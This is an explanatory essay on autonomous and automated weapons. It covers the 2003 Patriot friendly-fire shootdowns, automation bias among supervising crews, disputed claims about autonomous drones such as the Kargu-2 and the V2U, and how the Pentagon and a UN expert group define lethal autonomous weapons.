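The US Army first fielded the Patriot in January 1984 and later upgraded it to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In Iraq the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the signals from a radar.

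An engagement begins when the radar detects an object. The computer combines successive readings into a track, an estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. It then compares the object's flight profile with stored criteria for different kinds of target.

The battery also sends out a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns the right code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The Patriot's computer nevertheless used a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

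In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it what US policy calls an operator-supervised weapon. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are more ambiguous. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it.

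### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the aircraft's flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply, and the crew fired after having about a minute to decide.

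The computer therefore tracked and classified the aircraft, and people launched the missile, following their rules of engagement. The board found that many earlier decisions and faults had contributed to the shootdown.

The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. Broad criteria catch more real missiles, but they also misidentify more aircraft as missiles. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

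The IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, though a transponder power failure might have disabled both modes.

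The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters. It thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

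In training, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats more than false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. A battery could then still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

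On 2 April one battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected what appeared to be the same missile and concluded that it was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command's inquiry found that these matching reports made everyone more confident.

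There was no missile. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", or false ballistic trajectories. If such interference caused both reports, the second added little evidence, because both batteries made the same mistake for the same reason.

The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. In Central Command's summary, as reported by the Post, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more detailed, and he led the Army's later work on the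 vigilance of Patriot crews. In both accounts, the order that led to the launch came from the command centre.

People accepted the false track and made a launcher available, and the computer started the launch. The launch crew could still have aborted the missile after it left the launcher. The Patriot missile carried its own seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile at the end of the false track, the seeker found White's aircraft and homed in on it. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

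### Rare errors in a friendly sky

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though its counts give about 4,600 to 1. With so few real missiles, even a very low rate of misclassification can make a large share of alarms false.

Suppose that the system flags all nine real missiles, and that it also flags any given friendly flight as a missile with probability f. It will then produce 41,000f false alarms on average, and the share of all alarms that are false will be about

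41,000f / (41,000f + 9).

| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 451,000 | 0.09 | 9 | 1% |

The fourth row matches what happened. Patriots fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes, although they shot down only one flight in 20,500. Counting each flight once for every fire unit that tracked it makes the error rate look smaller still. About 60 Patriot fire units were in the theatre. If every one had tracked every flight, they would have made 2.46 million observations, and two mistakes would be an error rate of less than one in a million.

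The calculation is a simplification because the risk varied between flights. A Tornado with a dead transponder was in far more danger than the average aircraft. There may also have been more than two misclassifications, since crews may have rejected others. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough that pilots feared flying near them. Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

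The same error rate would matter much less in the kind of war the automatic mode was designed for. If 900 missiles arrived among 1,000 friendly flights, misclassifying one flight in 1,000 would add one false alarm to 900 real ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would nearly always be right. In Iraq, the same rate would have made four alarms in five false. The Defense Science Board similarly found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

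### Supervising instead of operating

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about a similar problem in his crews, an "unwarranted trust in automation". At his request, a team from the Army Research Laboratory began to investigate in 2004.

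Bias fairly describes the Army's general attitude, but it fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less well because they had little evidence against what their display showed. Whether it fits the F/A-18 case is disputed. An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough information to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight bias, in which people judge a decision by what they learned afterwards.

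Hawley argues that supervising an automatic weapon is harder than operating one. Someone who carries out each step of an engagement comes to understand the air battle by doing so. A supervisor mostly watches the computer do the work, and Vane described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When the computer makes an error, the supervisor must notice it, understand the situation and intervene, possibly within seconds.

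People are bad at staying alert when nothing unusual happens for hours. The longer a system works properly, the more they trust it and the less they check it. They also get less practice at controlling it themselves, so they become slower at it. Yet they need to step in when a case is unusual or ambiguous, which is when the most skill is required. Hawley concludes that automation often increases the need for training. After 1991, the Army instead cut training and used less experienced crews. It also relied on routine drills, which did not prepare crews for unfamiliar situations. In his view, a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

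The Patriot's design made supervision harder still. In automatic mode, operators had few ways to influence the computer's choices without switching the mode off. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls that a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is the recollection of someone whose warnings the Army had ignored, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews had learned to trust the system.

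Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF failures left them with too little time and information to overrule the computer. He thinks the way the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, developed the software mattered more. They fixed the requirements early and left most testing with operators until the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in crew training. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises without anyone producing a robust fix.

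Ding explains the origins of the problem persuasively, and Hawley makes much the same complaint about military development. But the Tornado case counts against Ding's doubts about crews. If the computer would have reclassified the aircraft after a short delay, training crews to wait when they safely could might have saved it. This design gap was also easier to foresee than the Roomba's trouble with pet waste, because the Army already had test results and warnings.

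### The case for automatic fire

A ballistic missile can arrive too soon after detection for people to work through the engagement themselves. In a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together, a crew that insisted on approving every step could lose control of the battle. Hawley accepts this. He supports highly automatic defences where the threat requires them and warns that crews can also trust a system too little.

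The Defense Science Board judged eight of the Patriots' nine engagements with enemy missiles in 2003 successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. A failure to intercept can be much worse than a mistaken launch. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding attributes the failure to a timing error that made the computer's tracking less precise the longer it ran without a restart.

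A more recent success came in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits American and Qatari Patriot batteries with defeating the attack and reports no American or Qatari casualties. 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack 'largest single Patriot engagement in US military history'* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that roughly 44 American soldiers had stayed behind to defend the base. This is good evidence that such defences are valuable, but it does not by itself show how much human approval the crews had time for.

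Allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles would not have saved White, because the batteries under the tactical director's command were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer had classified a false track as one. It might have helped the Tornado, whose attackers had a minute to think. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved, and no more missiles came after that. Hawley says this restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to get approval for a shot at a ballistic missile.

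### Who answered for the shootdowns

No one was punished for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the transponder failure among several factors (Caplin, 2004).

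In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who was closest to the order that led to the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, Dennis, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the operators responsible.

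As with the Therac-25, many people contributed to the shootdowns, including those who set the classification criteria, planned the flight routes, shortened the training and left known IFF problems unrepaired. The absence of punishment therefore does not establish a responsibility gap. Ding argues that military inquiries tend not to extend to such people, because the serving operators who usually staff the inquiries want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. His clearest evidence is the official report on an earlier disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with a highly automated combat system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The 153-page report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed Aegis.

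The inquiries led to changes. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out its inquiry's recommendations, which included checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added oversight to its firing decisions and accepted that the Patriot is sometimes wrong. It now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications and includes incidents like those of 2003 in their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

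### Mistakes since then

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic. The ship's strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week before. Hours after the group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the ship's crew had expected.

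On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. Many people assumed that a ground-based missile system had fired, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. Unnamed sources soon pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter jet instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported the same suspicion, and Central Command declined to comment on it. If the sources are right, a pilot mistook friendly aircraft for enemies three times in one morning, with no automatic missile battery involved.

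## Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions: when is a weapon autonomous?

The Israeli Harpy, in use since the 1990s, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and then destroys itself in striking a target. Like an anti-radiation missile, it attacks radars, but it can wait for a signal to appear. James Vincent described how it works in an article for The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A crew fires the Harpy from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. If an air-defence radar starts transmitting, the Harpy dives on it. The waiting is useful because troops often switch their radars off to avoid such attacks.

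A crew can launch a Harpy without knowing where its target radar is, according to the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). The crew chooses an area and a kind of target, and the weapon finds the individual radar. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous and independent". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the law and security site Just Security, says the Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon from the start.

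Vincent points out that if an autonomous weapon is any machine that targets combatants without human oversight, a land mine is one too. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told him that some people call loitering munitions autonomous weapons and others refuse to, partly because the line between automated and autonomous has shifted over the decades. It is easier to ask whether a person or a program picked the individual target in a particular strike.

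### Matching a signal and matching a picture

Radars transmit pulses of radio waves in patterns that differ between models. A seeker can measure the frequency of the waves, the length of each pulse and the interval between pulses, then compare them with a stored list. For example, the list might describe one air-defence radar as transmitting at 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz, in pulses of 6 to 7 microseconds, 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds apart. A signal at 3.02 gigahertz, with pulses of 6.4 microseconds every 2.55 milliseconds, fits all three ranges, so the program steers the weapon toward its source. A ship's navigation radar at 9.4 gigahertz does not fit, so the program ignores it.

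The program checks whether three numbers fall inside three stored ranges, much as a thermostat checks whether the temperature is below 64 degrees. It needs no information about what a radar is, who owns it or what it is for. The ICRC calls such a stored description a "target profile" and notes that the weapon's user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

The weapon may match the wrong signal, such as one from an airport's radar, a friendly unit's radar of the same model, or a cheap transmitter that the enemy has set up as a decoy. Wide ranges make such mistakes more likely, as the Patriot's broad criteria did. Even a correct match gives no information about people standing next to the antenna. The method's great advantage is that it is unlikely to mistake a passerby for a target. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told Vincent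 that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in their backpack.

An image-recognition model selects targets by their resemblance to the pictures it was trained on, such as pictures of tanks and lorries. In flight, the model gives each object in the camera image a label and a score, and the program treats any score above a threshold as a detection. It may miss a tank under a camouflage net or mistake a tractor at an unusual angle for a target. Kallenborn warned that such systems are brittle and might mistake a child for a soldier. He cited research in which changing a single pixel changed what a model recognised.

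Some targets are harder for a weapon to recognise than others. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, because they look so unlike anything else on the battlefield. But both armies in Ukraine also travel in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military without seeing soldiers get in. People are even harder to identify as lawful targets. In Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, gives the example of farmers who carry rifles to defend their land. He also doubts that image processing can reliably recognise fighters who are legally protected because they are unconscious or have internal injuries.

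Rare errors add up here, as they did in Iraq. Suppose a drone flies over five army lorries and 500 civilian ones, and its model detects 80 percent of the army lorries but mistakes 1 percent of the civilian ones for army lorries. It will report four army lorries and five civilian ones as targets, so more than half of its reports will be wrong.

Some weapons use both methods. The smaller model described in IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) has a radar seeker and a camera, so it can attack targets that are not transmitting. IAI says it can search for and engage "targets of all types", a much broader profile than a few kinds of radar.

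### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. STM has advertised that the drone's learning algorithms work against vehicles and people.

The Kargu-2 became famous because of one paragraph in a 548-page report published in 2021 by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors breaches of the arms embargo. The paragraph describes an offensive that the UN-recognised government in Tripoli launched on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and it also mentioned loitering munitions of other kinds. It added that the autonomous weapons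 were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "fire, forget and find".

If the panel is right, Kargu-2s were in Libya and could attack without a radio link. The word "find" suggests that they could also search for a target. But the panel's paragraph describes the weapons' programming, not any particular strike. It leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone hit a given convoy, whether the link was working at the time, and whether an operator had already picked the target. A drone that has no link can still chase a lorry that a person marked a minute earlier.

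The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone either. The phrase "significant casualties" in the report's next paragraph refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the drones were destroying. Even Vincent, whose article cautioned against reading too much into the report, took the phrase to mean Haftar's forces in general. McDonald noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

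The sourcing is also unclear. Trimble writes in *UN*, an article for Aviation Week, that a footnote attributes the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source. But in the report, the footnote comes after a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so it may not apply to the Kargu-2 claim. If it doesn't, the paragraph cites no source for how the Kargu-2s were programmed except an annex on the weapon.

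STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone does not attack autonomously and that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the panel's account. He said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

These denials deserve some weight, since STM knows its own software, but both men had an interest in the matter. STM's website had described an autonomous mode in which the drone identifies its target with AI. The button also proves little unless we know what it does, because an operator who presses it selects the target when approving an attack on a particular lorry, but not when starting a search. Neither man could rule out that someone in Libya had used the drone in a way its makers hadn't intended.

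The report attracted little notice when it came out in March 2021. In late May, Kallenborn wrote about it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He made his main claim conditional, writing that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'*. Other writers kept a "may" or a "possibly" but dropped other qualifications. Trimble's article describes a Kargu-2 hunting down Haftar's men, without the panel's "or". The headline of Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* adds that there was "no human input". By then, deaths and a single robot hunter had been added to the story.

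KPBS (2021), an American public radio station, described a "fire, forget and find" weapon as one that can guide itself once fired. That description also fits an ordinary guided missile whose target a pilot chose, so it leaves out the disputed part, "find", which is whether the weapon can find a target itself.

McDonald seems right to conclude that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that "we don't necessarily know" that anyone used it that way. Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied that someone did. He added that it would be hard to tell, because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

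### Holding a target after the link fails

In Ukraine, much of the demand for autonomy comes from radio jamming. A pilot who steers a drone through its camera often loses the picture near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this final approach.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, uses a simple form of target tracking. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how it works. The operator marks a target on the screen. The software then finds the object in each new camera image by its contrast and movement, and corrects the course to keep the drone pointed at it. If the link to the operator fails, the drone continues toward the target. The software does not classify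 the object, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus.

The Molniya therefore has operational autonomy in steering but not in choosing targets. If the software loses a lorry behind trees and locks on to another, the drone will attack something nobody chose, but because of a tracking error, not because it searched for a new target. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each. CSIS reports some 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with 400 of the more expensive Lancet, so this limited autonomy is already routine.

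In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack in June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, people selected the final groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The software could keep a quadcopter on course after it lost the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. If an operator chose a row of bombers and the software picked one of them, both took part in the selection. The operator made the more important choice, because the software could not choose something other than the bombers.

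Some weapons can do more than their users let them. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. If an army removed that requirement, the drone would become autonomous in selecting targets without any visible change. Just Security therefore argues that autonomy depends on what people permit as well as on what the machine can do.

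### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the strongest known candidate for a drone that selects its own targets in combat. It first appeared in the fighting in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence says it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running AI models. It probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). But it had a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which could let a pilot fly it manually.

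The modem complicates the most alarming report about the drone. In May 2025, seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel depot and a market. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who works with the military and has examined recovered drones, said that they had apparently detected a cluster of vehicles and some people, formed a circle and attacked. Assuming that the targets were civilian and the drones selected them, Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or that Russian programmers may have programmed it to attack both because soldiers also use civilian vehicles.

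A third possibility is that a person chose the targets. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so the seven drones may well have had them too. CSIS writes that the group "deviated from a preplanned mission", but an observer on the ground can see drones circle and dive without knowing their mission. The strike is good evidence that the drones coordinated their flight, but much weaker evidence that they selected their own targets.

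*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper that returns to the V2U, contains two statements that seem to conflict. It states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone, but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. If the examiners missed nothing, nobody could have steered the later drones after launch or approved their attacks. Someone could still have picked a target beforehand and loaded its position, as people do with cruise missiles. But the drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. This makes it less likely that they only flew to preset positions, since object detection would be of little use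 for that.

It is less clear which targets the later V2Us searched for. CSIS says they recognise vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a class, such as "truck" or "person". Without the list of classes and the rule for choosing among them, outsiders cannot tell whether the drones searched for howitzers or attacked the first vehicle they detected.

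So Russia has probably fielded a drone that picks individual targets without a person's approval, and the statement about "fully autonomous systems" is defensible in that sense. CSIS's own longer study more cautiously says that Russia has "likely" done so. The denial that anyone has end-to-end autonomy depends on a stricter standard, under which a user gives the machine a goal and it plans the route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. Examiners have found nothing in a V2U that shows it can do all of this. The earlier drones fit the June 2025 finding in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine-learning functions generally still needed some communication with an operator.

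Missing parts can also mislead. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya that struck a Ukrainian facility and had a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. It may have chosen its own target or flown to one somebody loaded before take-off. One damaged drone is weaker evidence than several recovered V2Us that all lack the same part.

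### What could prove it afterwards

Video of a strike rarely settles whether the weapon was acting autonomously. Russian reports credited an upgraded Lancet with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, and a Lancet operator has described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Their opinion is useful, but inferring who was in control from a flight path is less direct than other kinds of evidence.

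| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage with no modem or antenna | Nobody could approve the strike by radio | Whether someone chose the target before launch |
| Recovered software | What the drone could recognise, and whether it needed approval to attack | Which functions were switched on |
| Mission settings | The area, target types and permissions that people chose | What the drone met in flight |
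| Link records | When the drone and operator last exchanged data | What the operator had already selected |
| Onboard log | The order of detection, selection, approval and attack | Why the model gave an object a high score |

The onboard log is the most valuable of these because it records the order of events, which determines whether a person or the program selected the target. A bystander's video could look the same in both cases. If the log shows an operator marking a lorry at 14:02:12, the link failing at 14:02:20 and the drone hitting the lorry at 14:02:31, a person selected the target and terminal guidance steered the drone to it. If the log instead shows the link failing at 14:02:20 and the program first detecting the lorry at 14:02:25, the program selected it.

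Investigators will often lack such a log. The explosion may destroy the drone's computer, and the attacker keeps the records from the control station and has little reason to share them. The defender recovers the wreckage, and sometimes a drone that failed to explode. The early V2Us used a Ukrainian mobile network, so the network operator might also have records of when a SIM card was connected. Those records could show that a link existed, but probably not what was sent over it.

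Responsibility for a wrongful strike depends on this evidence. In the Lieber Institute article, Nasu argues that artificial intelligence creates no accountability gap, because commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. He says they can meet their legal duties by limiting where and when a drone operates without supervision, for instance to areas where they have good reason to expect no civilians. But to judge whether a commander met those duties, a court must know what area and target types were set and what the commander knew about the drone's errors.

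If an operator saw the market at Velykyi Burluk on a screen and marked it, that operator would be the obvious person to blame. If the drones chose the targets because programmers had listed civilian vehicles, investigators would need to find out who ordered that and which commanders knew. If the model mistook the vehicles for military ones, investigators would need to examine its training and testing, and the decision to send the drones near a village. If the operator blames the software and the manufacturer blames the operator, outsiders can't show who is right without the drones' logs or settings.

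## How the Pentagon and the United Nations define an autonomous weapon

Official definitions of autonomous weapons also depend on who or what selects the target. The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The United Nations definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The two definitions agree closely on what it means for a person to select a target. They differ over weapons that can select their own targets but are not used that way.

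### The Pentagon's three categories

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The directive also defines operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons.

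| Category | What the weapon does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator | A late-model V2U, if it searches for targets as reported |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Does the same, but an operator can step in and stop it | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
| Semi-autonomous | Is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected | A Molniya drone that keeps flying at a marked lorry after losing its link |

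A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A "fire and forget" missile that finds its target only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if troops follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The missile's category therefore depends on how troops use it as well as on its software.

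An operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting all tanks, or all tanks of one model, would be too general. The directive does not apply to mines, so the Pentagon does not have to decide whether a land mine is an autonomous weapon.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships from attacks that come too fast or with too many weapons at once. The Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

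The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapons for offensive use. Just Security also knows of no reports that the military has deployed one. That may be current practice, but the directive sets out a procedure for approving such weapons.

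The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. A commander might exercise judgment by sending a weapon like the Harpy into an area where she has good reason to expect only enemy radars, and nobody would then judge the individual target.

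The directive's other requirements make the standard more specific. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions and check for unexpected behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive calls for reducing the risk of hitting the wrong target to "acceptable levels" and notes that this does not mean never attacking.

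### What the UN text adds

The UN experts met formally for 30 days over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties and said the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. The group calls this description a characterization because states may still revise it.

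An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system still counted if an operator had set the target's parameters, or if people used it only to destroy objects.

The group changed this wording before adopting it. The final text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But in den Bosch had explained its key phrases shortly before the group adopted it, and an automatic United Nations transcript records his explanation.

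In the new version, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, including how the weapon attacks. In den Bosch said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," regardless of its primary function or the purpose its designers had in mind. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

He also explained a distinction that the December draft did not make. If personnel give a weapon a category of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that category to attack, the characterization covers the weapon. A "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. By implication, a weapon that can attack only such a group is not a lethal autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction between a class of targets and a specific target group.

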